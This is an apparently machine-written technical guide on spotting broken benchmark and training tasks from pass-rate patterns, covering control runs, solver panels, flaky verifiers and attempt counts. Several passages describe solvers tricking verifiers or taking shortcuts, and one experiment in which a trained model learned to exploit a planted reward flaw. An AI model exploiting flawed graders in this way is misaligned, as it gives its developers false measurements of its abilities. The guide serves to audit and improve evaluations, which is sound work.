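# Using solver pass-rate patterns to find flawed evaluation and training tasks

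## What solver results can and cannot show about a task

Developers of large language models test their models on benchmarks, which are collections of automatically graded tasks, and train them on similar tasks using reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts each task several times, a grading program gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. Both testing and training assume that the grades are right, but they are often wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for models that operate websites and desktop software, and judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts to be wrong. In 10.7% of the 150 cases, the model had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken.

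Reading every task closely is slow, so people who build benchmarks and training sets use models' results as a first filter. They run several models on each task and look for odd patterns, such as a task that every model fails, or one that weak models pass and strong models fail. They flag these tasks for review. A flag doesn't prove that a task is flawed, because a sound task can usually produce the same pattern.

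### The parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into four parts. The instruction tells the model what to do. The environment contains the files, software and data the model works with. The reference solution is the task author's own answer. The verifier, which can be a set of tests, an answer key or a judge, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Many flaws are mismatches between two parts that each look fine alone.

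OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a good example, pylint-4551, in detail. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task pairs a real request to an open-source Python project with the code change the project's developers made to resolve it. In pylint-4551, the instruction is a user's complaint about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code that state what type of value a variable holds. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`. The environment is the project's code before the change, and the reference solution is the developers' change. The verifier has two groups of tests, both hidden from the model. The first group fails on the old code and should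 pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passes before and after the change, and catches damage to existing features.

The flaw is a single line in a test file that imports `get_annotation`, a function the developers added in their change. The user's complaint does not mention that function. A programmer who fixes the diagrams correctly but picks another name gets an import error before the tests in that file can run. Three software engineers reviewed every candidate task before OpenAI admitted it to the set, and this one still passed. Running the reference solution would not have exposed the problem either, because it defines the function that the tests import.

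A solver is a model together with its scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop through which it attempts a task. A panel is the set of solvers that an auditor runs on the same tasks. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, for one solver or for the whole panel. The response matrix is the table of results, with one row per solver and one column per task. If five solvers each attempt pylint-4551 ten times and two of the fifty attempts pass, the panel's pass rate is 4%. That column of the matrix doesn't show whether the solvers struggled with class diagrams or merely failed to guess a name.

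A verifier produces a false failure when it rejects a valid solution and a false pass when it accepts an invalid or incomplete one. Papers on training, including *Rate or Fate?* (2026), call these errors false negatives and false positives.

### Kinds of flaw

A broken environment causes failures that have nothing to do with the solver. Dong and colleagues found a task to report the computer's battery percentage on a virtual machine whose power-supply folder was empty, and a restaurant search that stopped at a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. For an auditor, these cases belong with the false failures, even though the verifier rejected no valid solution, since the solver could not reach one.

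Pylint-4551 has a verifier stricter than its instruction, which also produces false failures. The excess strictness can be very small. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a hand check of 20 task environments that found format defects, including byte-exact comparisons of separator spacing that the instruction had never specified. A similar flaw is an instruction that omits functionality the verifier tests. In sympy-18199, another task from SWE-bench Verified, the original code change fixed three separate problems with one mathematical function. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often make the described fix correctly and still fail. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found tests that enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of them, and tests for unstated functionality in 18.8%.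 The two flaws are not sharply distinct, and a task's author can often fix either by loosening the tests or adding a sentence to the instruction.

A misleading instruction is worse than an incomplete one, because it produces false failures among the solvers that follow it. Tu and colleagues found a task that asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, while the evaluation script searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes another case from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Some of METR's tasks asked the solver to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

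Two flaws can cause valid solutions to fail and invalid ones to pass. A wrong answer key rejects the correct answer and accepts the answer of any solver that repeats the task author's mistake. The hand check in *ProbeAgent* found one wrong expected value in its 20 environments. Nondeterminism can make the same solution pass on one run and fail on the next, for instance because the verifier times out on a busy machine. This mostly causes valid solutions to fail, though an erratic test can also pass a bad one. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, says task authors should see no failures in hundreds of repeat runs of the verifier.

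Tests that check too little produce false passes. A solver's fix may handle the one case the instruction mentions, fail on similar cases, and still pass because no test covers them.

Leakage is harder to classify. The answer reaches the solver through its training data or the environment, and the resulting solution may be valid, so the verifier can be correct to accept it even though the pass doesn't show that the solver has the ability being tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes outcome validity, where a positive result means the solver succeeded at the task, from task validity, where success means the solver has the capability in question. Leakage breaks task validity and can leave outcome validity intact, but a leaked pass misleads an auditor as much as a false one does.

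Leakage can also hide another flaw. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter named `edit_only` that the instruction does not explicitly specify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved this task and 30 others that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for this one included the memorized detail that the parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software. An auditor who saw only the pass would have had no reason to look at the tests.

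### Why one pattern has several causes

A pass rate depends on the solver's ability, the task's difficulty and the task's flaws. It counts every attempt the verifier accepts, whether valid or invalid, so a pass rate of 20% could arise in several ways. The solver may write a valid solution one time in five, and the verifier may judge every attempt correctly. Or the solver may succeed four times in five, and the verifier may reject three quarters of its valid solutions. Or the solver may never succeed, and the verifier may accept a fifth of its invalid attempts.

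*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production history of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks that outside contributors submit and reviewers accept or reject. Submissions rejected as too easy had a mean pass rate of 0.64, so the rate does carry information about difficulty. But ambiguous or underspecified submissions averaged 0.17, and broken or nondeterministic ones 0.18. Submissions rejected because the verifier was fitted too closely to one solution or because the task was too hard averaged 0.10, a category that combines a flaw with an innocent cause. Submissions whose verifier a solver could trick averaged 0.41, which is too ordinary to draw a flag. A language model assigned the rejection reasons in a single pass over the review discussions, so the exact means deserve some caution, but the overlap among the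 low pass rates is clear.

People disagree about how suspicious a very low pass rate should be. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is most often broken. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at 125 tasks that no solver had honestly passed, and 78 of them passed a series of validity checks. In *ProbeAgent*, the auditors re-ran nine environments that every solver had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because pylint-4551 would pass the same check.

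A panel of solvers helps because it shows how different solvers do on the same task. If one solver beats another across most of a benchmark but loses to it on a single task, difficulty alone is a poor explanation, and the task deserves a look. So does a task on which several solvers arrive at the same wrong answer, which Bercovich calls "usually fishy." Neither pattern proves that a task is flawed, since solvers built on similar models can share a blind spot. Statistical methods can rank tasks by how badly they fit the rest of the response matrix, but they use the same passes and failures, so their results are equally ambiguous.

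The table lists the main patterns, with the check that most cheaply separates the innocent causes from the others.

| Pattern | Innocent causes | Flawed-task causes | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every solver fails | The task is beyond the whole panel; the time or token budget is too small; the scaffold lacks a needed tool | Broken environment; wrong answer key; verifier stricter than the instruction; unstated or misleading requirement | Run the reference solution through the verifier; if it passes, read the error messages of several failed attempts |
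| Weaker solvers beat stronger ones | Chance, with few attempts; different scaffolds; a weaker solver that happens to be good at this kind of work | Misleading instruction that careful solvers follow; verifier that rejects a better approach; answer key with a common mistake in it; leakage to some solvers only | Repeat the attempts; if the reversal persists, compare a strong solver's failure with a weak solver's pass |
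| Results change between runs | The task lies at the edge of what the solver can do | Nondeterministic verifier; live websites; files left over from earlier runs; an instruction with two readings | Save one solution and run the verifier on it many times |
| Every solver passes | The task is easy, or models have outgrown it | Tests that check too little; leakage | Submit an empty solution and a deliberately wrong one |
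| Solvers pass with too little work | The solver knows an efficient route | Shortcut past the verifier; leaked answer; tests that inspect only the surface | Read the full record of the shortest passing attempt and find where the answer came from |

### What flawed tasks do to scores and to training

In evaluation, false failures lower scores and false passes raise them. Both affect some solvers more than others, so rankings change too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%, though it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scaffold. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor read 34,285 tasks from 168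 benchmarks, and it reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks, including pylint-4551. Dropping the tasks with issues raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and reordered the models, although dropping tasks that solvers mostly fail would raise the average even where the auditor was wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, is broken. False passes also distort rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) reported that adding tests and repaired results parsing changed 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for about half of that benchmark's tasks, which rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had previously passed and moved the leading system from first place to fifth. Some of the new tests were too strict at first, and 53 tasks needed correction.

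In training, grading errors affect what the model learns. Common training methods compare a solver's attempts at a task with one another, so a task on which every attempt fails teaches nothing and wastes computation, while a false pass rewards a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning down. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested errors of this kind by flipping test results at random, with new errors drawn each time a task came up. Errors from a flawed task do not average out in the same way because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a weak set of tests that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every attempt. The damage need not be large, and the models in that study improved over their starting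 point even with the weak tests. It becomes severe when a model can learn to trigger the error reliably. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted a flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

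## Running the solvers and checking that results repeat

Each entry in the response matrix should record how a solver performed on a task. But crashed machines, short time limits and erratic verifiers also cause failures, and these look much like failures caused by a hard or flawed task. An auditor therefore starts with runs that involve no solver, then chooses a panel of solvers, and then checks that the same work gets the same verdict twice.

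### Control runs

In three control runs, the verifier must accept the reference solution, reject an empty attempt that leaves the environment untouched, and reject an answer that the auditor knows is wrong. If the reference solution fails, either the environment is broken or the verifier rejects work that the task's author considers correct, and a solver's failure on that task means little until someone finds out which. If the empty attempt passes, the verifier may be checking nothing, or the environment may already contain the finished work. The known wrong answer catches a verifier that only checks whether some output exists in the right place.

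These checks don't need a model, so they take little enough compute to run on every task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solution and an empty attempt on all 642 tasks of their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Every reference solution passed and every empty attempt failed.

Running each control several times is better than running it once. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, ran both controls three times on 120 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, with the network switched off. The controls gave the expected results on 113 tasks. Of the other seven, four ran out of memory, two had reference solutions that failed in every setup the team tried, and one had a reference solution that could not be graded without downloading a missing library.

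A reference solution that once passed may now fail, because packages, public interfaces and web pages change after a benchmark's release, so an old record of a pass isn't enough. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 28 that needed repair, 12 of them at least partly because something outside the task had changed. Cheap language models that audited the same tasks agreed poorly about which ones outside changes had affected. But every such change had broken the task's reference solution, so rerunning the solutions was enough to find the affected tasks.

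In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built control runs into a training set of 520 small programs. Each program generates visual puzzles, such as finding an angle in a triangle, and checks the answers. Before any training, the team generated 8,320 puzzles by sampling each program at four difficulty levels with four random seeds per level. On each puzzle, the verifier had to score the correct answer 1.0 and a fixed wrong answer 0.0. Other checks looked for crashes, blank images and missing text. A program's grade was its lowest pass rate across the checks. An A required 98%, so one bad puzzle among a program's 16 was enough to lose it. Of the 520 programs, 502 earned an A, and the team rewrote the other 18.

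The TRON gate does not include an empty attempt. More seriously, the same program computes the correct answer and later checks it, so a program with a wrong formula would accept its own wrong answer and get an A. A fixed wrong answer is also easy to reject. An auditor learns more from a near miss, such as the deliberately broken copies of reference solutions used in *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a networked game engine. Solvers' old failures are a poor substitute because the recorded verdicts may be wrong. When Ding and colleagues replayed 112 attempts that SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers had recorded as failures, nine passed in every run, and the team did not establish why.

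Even a perfect set of controls would have missed the flaw in pylint-4551. Ding and colleagues found a less obvious case of grading fitted too closely to the reference solution. They reconstructed a grading setup that works offline and supplies only the libraries the reference solution needs. On 11 tasks whose reference solutions changed a library version, it accepted every reference solution. It rejected six of 15 model attempts that had passed ordinary grading, but accepted all six once the team supplied the libraries those attempts specified. The team chose tasks where trouble was likely, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens. Still, an auditor who changes a grading setup should replay some previously accepted attempts along with the reference solution. *ProbeAgent* adds a review of the instruction and the code to its control runs, because the runs alone miss some shortcuts.

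### Choosing the panel

The panel should include both strong and weak solvers. A task that every solver fails may just be hard if none of them is strong, and reversals can't appear without a weak solver. The range of ability has to suit the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the weakest of the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested still solved 87.2% of the tasks, so a useful weak solver there would have to be weaker than all eleven.

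The models should also come from several developers, because similar models can share weaknesses and may refuse the same tasks. A refusal looks like any other failure in a table of passes and fails. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals.

The choice of scaffold can affect both token use and pass rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold can also be incompatible with a task's environment. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by the developer Z.ai, which found that the Claude Code scaffold crashed because the tasks' environments lacked a standard package.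 Z.ai reported that environment fixes of this sort raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An auditor who ran every model in Claude Code would have seen those crashes as failures by the whole panel.

Dan and colleagues used a good design for a small panel. They ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 in Codex, and both models in a third scaffold, mini-swe-agent. If both models fail a task in the shared scaffold but pass it in their own, the shared scaffold is probably the cause. A language model then read the failed attempts and flagged 54 of the 731 original tasks as having rejected a reasonable solution. A separate audit that read only the task files had missed 39 of those. Both models are strong, however, so the panel can't show a reversal between weak and strong solvers. Adding one cheap, weaker model in the shared scaffold would fix that.

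### Time, memory and crashes

A solver can fail a task just because the time limit is too short. When Buchanan and colleagues ran the repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the solver ran out of time in more than half of all failed attempts. The share was 18% with one scaffold and 68% with another. When they gave some solvers up to 32 times the original limit, few attempts timed out except among the smallest models, so most of the remaining failures had some other cause.

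The longer limit also narrowed the gap between scaffolds. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. With the short limit, an auditor would have seen many tasks that Codex passed and Terminus-2 failed, and might have looked for flaws in those tasks when Terminus-2 was only slower.

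The effect of memory is more complicated. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results from running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model and one scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest setting enforced each task's stated CPU and memory exactly, so the system killed any attempt that went over, even briefly. The loosest had no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the stated resources and 0.5% with no limits.

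Scores barely changed between the strict setting and three times the resources, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory let the model use methods that a tight limit rules out. The unlimited setting finished 6 points above the strict one. In one task, a solver can write a statistical model from scratch or build it with a large set of standard packages, but under the tight limit it ran out of memory just installing the packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

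For benchmarks that publish scores, Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each attempt a set amount of memory and killing it only at a higher threshold, with the two close enough that scores are about the same at either one. An audit can be more generous, since it first has to establish whether the task can be passed at all. If solvers pass only with far more time or memory than the task allows, the stated limit may be the flaw. Buchanan and colleagues set the minimum limit at 1.5 times what the reference solution and the verifier used. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time.

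Some attempts will still end for reasons unrelated to the solver's ability. Buchanan and colleagues set aside about 27% of their raw attempts because of crashed machines, interrupted model services, login errors and similar faults. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, reports that 141 of the 746 failed attempts it examined had crashed before the solver took a step. GameEngineBench counts crashes, missing results and timeouts as failures. This rule works for a leaderboard, but an audit that follows it loses the information that would explain the failure.

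The matrix therefore needs more than two values. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has separate labels for a solver that ran out of time, a verifier that ran out of time, and an "environment block", where the solver tried in good faith but met a real obstacle such as a missing file or an unreachable network. An auditor can add labels for crashes before the first step and for other verifier failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a model judge receives only part of a code change, without warning, and still returns a verdict even though it hasn't seen all the code the solver wrote.

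These outcomes need different treatment:

- Crashes and verifier failures stay out of the pass rate, and the auditor repeats the attempt or the grading. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, do something similar in training, where attempts that end in execution failures carry no weight.
- Environment blocks go to review, because they are direct evidence about the task.
- Timeouts get their own column, but the verifier should still grade whatever the solver left behind. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed.

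Counting crashes for each task is also useful. If one task crashes far more often than other tasks, its stated memory is probably too small.

### How many attempts to run

If a solver passes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a true pass rate of 10%, that is 59% for five attempts and 4% for thirty. So an auditor who runs five attempts and sees no pass has learned very little about whether the solver can do the task.

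| True pass rate | No pass in 5 attempts | No pass in 10 | No pass in 30 | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 299 |

The same formula also gives the highest pass rate compatible with *n* attempts and no passes. At 95% confidence, this limit is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 failures, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300, about 1%. With very few attempts, the shortcut overestimates the limit. For five failures it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

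The formula applies to any event that has not happened yet. Ding and colleagues replayed 59 accepted attempts under a stricter grading policy, which rejected none. The exact upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%, and the rule of three gives 5.1%. They wanted to rule out a rate of 3%, which would have required 99 attempts with no rejections.

The upper limit in their case also depends on whether the attempts are independent, since the 59 attempts came from only 25 tasks. If attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, it is safer to count tasks. Zero rejections in 25 tasks gives an upper limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks affected.

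Attempts by one model family have the same problem. Thirty failures by one solver put a limit on that solver's pass rate, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the task is passable, because all thirty attempts share the same training and the same gaps. If half of all model families pass a sound task half the time and the other half never pass it, thirty attempts by one randomly chosen family will produce no pass about 50% of the time. Five attempts by each of six families will produce no pass only 2% of the time. Real families are less independent than this because they learn from much of the same public text, so 2% is optimistic, but spreading the attempts across families is clearly the better use of the money.

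Not every task needs thirty attempts. Bercovich recommends running attempts in batches of five and reading what the failures have in common. An auditor who is only checking whether a task is passable can stop at the first pass that holds up on inspection. For a solver with a true pass rate of 10% and a limit of thirty attempts, this takes about ten attempts on average. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses a more formal stopping rule, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible pass rates after every result and stops once the evidence clearly favours one. But stopping at the first pass biases the estimated pass rate upwards, so tasks that stop early need a fixed number of attempts before anyone compares solvers on them.

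Comparing solvers takes more attempts than people tend to expect. If a strong solver's true pass rate on a task is 60% and a weak solver's is 40%, the weak solver will record more passes 17% of the time when each makes five attempts. A benchmark with a hundred such tasks would therefore show about 17 reversals even if none of the tasks were flawed. With thirty attempts each, the chance of a reversal on a task falls to about 4%.

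Making the model less random does not remove the need for repeats. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. The paper advises deciding the number of runs in advance with a power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

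### Separating the solver from the verifier and the environment

When a solver passes a task on some attempts and fails on others, it has usually done different things each time. But an erratic verifier or environment also produces mixed results, and two tests can distinguish these causes.

One way to check that results repeat is to store a single attempt and grade it repeatedly. In a programming task, this means saving the solver's code changes as a patch, applying the patch to a fresh copy of the environment, and running the verifier. The fresh copy matters because a solver can leave behind files that affect the verdict. Dan and colleagues found that lock files from interrupted commands and old compiled files could survive into grading. If the verdict on a stored patch changes between regrades, the solver can't be the reason.

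Detecting an inconsistent verifier can take many regrades of the same attempt. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a correct attempt 20% of the time. Five regrades will all pass with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so they will miss this serious fault a third of the time. Fourteen regrades will all pass only 4% of the time. Smaller faults take more regrades to find. By the rule of three, it takes 300 clean regrades to show that the error rate is below about 1%, which is roughly the standard Bercovich sets by demanding hundreds of clean runs. Grading usually takes far fewer resources than solving, so this many regrades is often practical. An auditor should regrade at least one failed attempt as well as a passing one, since a wrongly rejected solution will be among the failures.

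The second test is to replay the reference solution from the beginning in newly built environments, preferably on different days and on more than one machine. Regrading a stored patch tests only the grading stage, so it can't reveal a download server that was down while the solver was working, or an environment that builds differently each time. If the regrades and the replays both give consistent results, the variation most likely comes from the solver. It could still come from a part of the environment that the reference solution doesn't use.

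GameEngineBench regraded all 1,210 of its submissions, and no verdict changed. If the submissions were independent, that would put the average rate at which verdicts change below about 0.25%. But with only one regrade per submission, a fault confined to one or two tasks could easily have gone undetected.

Ding and colleagues ran a larger test on the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. They regraded 1,929 recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, to imitate a busy machine. Only two attempts got mixed verdicts, both on the same task. But 23 attempts, or 1.19%, got the same verdict in all six regrades but a different one in the archive. Seven of these mismatches came from a later revision of the task's list of tests.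 Nine were on tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which the isolated machines could not reach. The last seven, all on one task, had no explanation and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the environments with newer versions changed the majority verdict on 16 attempts.

Repetition on one machine found two unstable attempts, while changes of machine, date or environment version affected many more. An auditor who skips the replays in fresh environments will miss most of this instability. The absolute numbers are small, but SWE-bench Verified is one of the most heavily used and checked benchmarks, and a new set of tasks will probably be less stable.

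Recreating the old conditions takes care. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed changes to test files from each patch before grading it. Ding and colleagues noticed this only by comparing file sizes and checksums, and would otherwise have regraded different code from what was originally graded.

It also helps to decide beforehand how to handle occasional control failures. In a follow-up on 63 more tasks, one reference solution crashed in one of its three runs. The team had decided in advance that any such failure would invalidate the study, so they had to report the whole follow-up as inconclusive. They also mention a training pipeline that retries a failing reference solution up to ten times. That is very lenient, because a task whose reference solution passes only one time in five would still be accepted 89% of the time.

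Retrying solvers' attempts until they pass is worse, because it turns the verifier's errors into passes. If a verifier wrongly accepts a bad attempt 5% of the time, the attempt has a 51% chance of being accepted at least once in fourteen tries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this "score-shopping" when the verifier is deterministic, and accepts a retry only if the record shows that the infrastructure changed but the attempt and the verifier did not. It recommends logging every regrade as a separate entry, so that the number of tries behind a pass stays visible.

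### Finding the cause

Software engineers call nondeterministic tests flaky. AgentAssay cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. An auditor can test for most of the usual causes by regrading the same stored attempt, changing one condition at a time.

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Download errors; verdicts that differ between machines or dates | Regrade with the network on and off |
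| Clocks | Failures after a certain date or at certain hours | Regrade with the system clock moved |
| Random seeds | Small numerical differences; test names that change | Fix the seed, then try several others |
| Test order | A test that passes alone and fails in the full suite, or the reverse | Run tests one at a time, then shuffled |
| Resource limits | Killed processes; more failures on a busy machine | Regrade with few and with many processors, and with more memory |
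| Model judges | Borderline answers that change verdict | Regrade with the judge's version and prompt fixed |

Many of the faults that Dan and colleagues repaired were in this list. One testing tool chose its own number of parallel workers, started as many as 128 for small test files, and crashed with a message that no tests had run. The team capped the number of workers at four on 239 tasks. On 253 tasks, the verifier had been running an entire project's tests when only a few counted. Limiting it to the relevant parts removed out-of-memory failures and timeouts. The team also found old compiled files whose size and timestamp matched the new source code, so the verifier loaded and graded the unrepaired program. A correct solution would have failed there for a reason not visible in the solver's patch.

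Random values in test names can make unchanged code look broken. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which ran projects' tests on proposed code changes, identified Go tests by their full names. Some of those names contained port numbers and random seeds that changed on every run. Even when the code had not changed, some tests seemed to have vanished and new ones to have appeared, and the system wrongly reported this as damage.

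A common remedy is to run the tests several times, list those that give mixed results, and ignore them afterward. This works only if the list is stable. For Consul, a large networking project, three runs during a bad period listed 225 tests, while ten runs during a calmer period listed only 120. About 96% of the failures that the system attributed to code changes in Consul were false, and the study dropped the project. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates also varied with the time of day, probably because model services respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure the effect. They suggest running at several times and on several days.

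Model judges need the same treatment as any other verifier. Their version should also be fixed, since a provider may update the model behind a service. Reading the grading code does not replace repeated runs. Buchanan and colleagues tried an auditing workflow that combined a language model's reading of each task with a run of the reference solution. On 34 tasks drawn from a wider collection, the workflow missed nondeterministic grading in a quantum-computing task, which people found when they checked the same tasks by hand.

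Once the auditor has fixed a flaky verifier, they can regrade the stored attempts, which takes far less compute than running the solvers again. Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show when regrading is enough. The first number changes when something the solver sees or uses has changed, so old attempts no longer count and everyone has to run again. The second changes when only the verifier has changed, so old attempts just need regrading. If the third changes, the old results still stand.

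## Tasks that every solver fails

When every attempt by every solver fails, the task may be broken, so that valid solutions fail, or it may be sound but too hard for the whole panel. Benchmark builders want the second kind, because a benchmark that current models have already solved can't measure the next ones. Auditors of different benchmarks have reached very different conclusions about how common each kind is. Much of the difference comes from how hard the benchmarks are, and some from how the auditors checked.

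### How the odds depend on the benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a task is broken once every solver has failed it:

P(broken | all-fail) = P(all-fail | broken) × P(broken) / P(all-fail)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are broken, and 70% of the broken tasks get no passes from any solver. The other 30% get an occasional pass, perhaps because a solver guesses an unstated name or remembers the answer from training. If 5% of the 900 sound tasks also get no passes, then every solver fails 70 broken tasks and 45 sound ones. A task that every solver fails therefore has a 70/115, or about 61%, chance of being broken.

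If the sound tasks were much harder, so that all solvers failed the same half of them, and the broken tasks stayed the same, the tasks that every solver fails would include 450 sound ones and the same 70 broken ones. The probability that such a task is broken would fall to 70/520, or 13%.

A task that every solver fails is stronger evidence of a flaw on the easy set, where a good panel passes nearly every sound task, than on the hard set, where the whole panel often fails sound tasks too. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the whole panel fails broken tasks than sound ones. On the easy set, the panel fails 70% of broken tasks and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of 14. On the hard set, it fails 70% of broken tasks and 50% of sound ones, a ratio of 1.4. If the panel failed 70% of sound tasks too, the ratio would be 1, and an all-fail task would be no more likely to be broken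 than any other task.

The share of broken tasks in the whole set also matters. The table still assumes that every solver fails 70% of the broken tasks.

| Share of sound tasks that every solver fails | 5% of all tasks broken | 10% broken | 30% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 89% | 97% |
| 5% | 42% | 61% | 86% |
| 20% | 16% | 28% | 60% |
| 50% | 7% | 13% | 38% |

In both worked cases, an auditor who reviews every task that every solver failed finds 70 broken tasks and misses another 30 because at least one solver passed them. The auditor reads fewer than two tasks for each broken one found on the easy set, but more than seven on the hard set.

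Nobody knows these rates before an audit, but the auditor does know what share of the tasks are all-fail, which helps limit what fraction of them can be broken. If 40% of the tasks are all-fail and the auditor is confident that no more than 10% of the set is broken, then at most a quarter of the all-fail tasks can be broken. There is no lower limit, because the broken tasks might all be ones that at least one solver passed.

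The same arithmetic applies when people build hard benchmarks by discarding every task that solvers can pass. If the builder of the easy set above keeps only the all-fail tasks, 61% of the resulting benchmark will be broken. Rejected submissions to Terminal-Bench 3 show that flawed tasks do often have low pass rates. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found pass rates of 0.2 or less in about 42% of the 349 rejected submissions that solvers had attempted.

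All-fail tasks also become more suspect as a benchmark ages, because improving models start to pass the sound ones while many of the broken ones stay unsolved. A builder may have been right to keep an all-fail task at release, but should check it again once it is among the last few unsolved tasks.

### Audits that found mostly flaws

SWE-bench Verified had reached that stage by early 2026. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw a reviewer reported.

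They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible. Most of these flaws were the overly strict tests and unstated requirements described earlier, and 5.1% of the audited tasks had flaws of other kinds.

These tasks were often failed, which is a looser criterion than failed every time. OpenAI selected them using only one model, o3, which may have passed some of the 138 in many of its 64 runs. The percentage found flawed applies only to these tasks. It amounts to about 82 of them, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI reported no matching review of the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The audit therefore shows that flaws were common among the often-failed tasks, but not how much more common they were than elsewhere.

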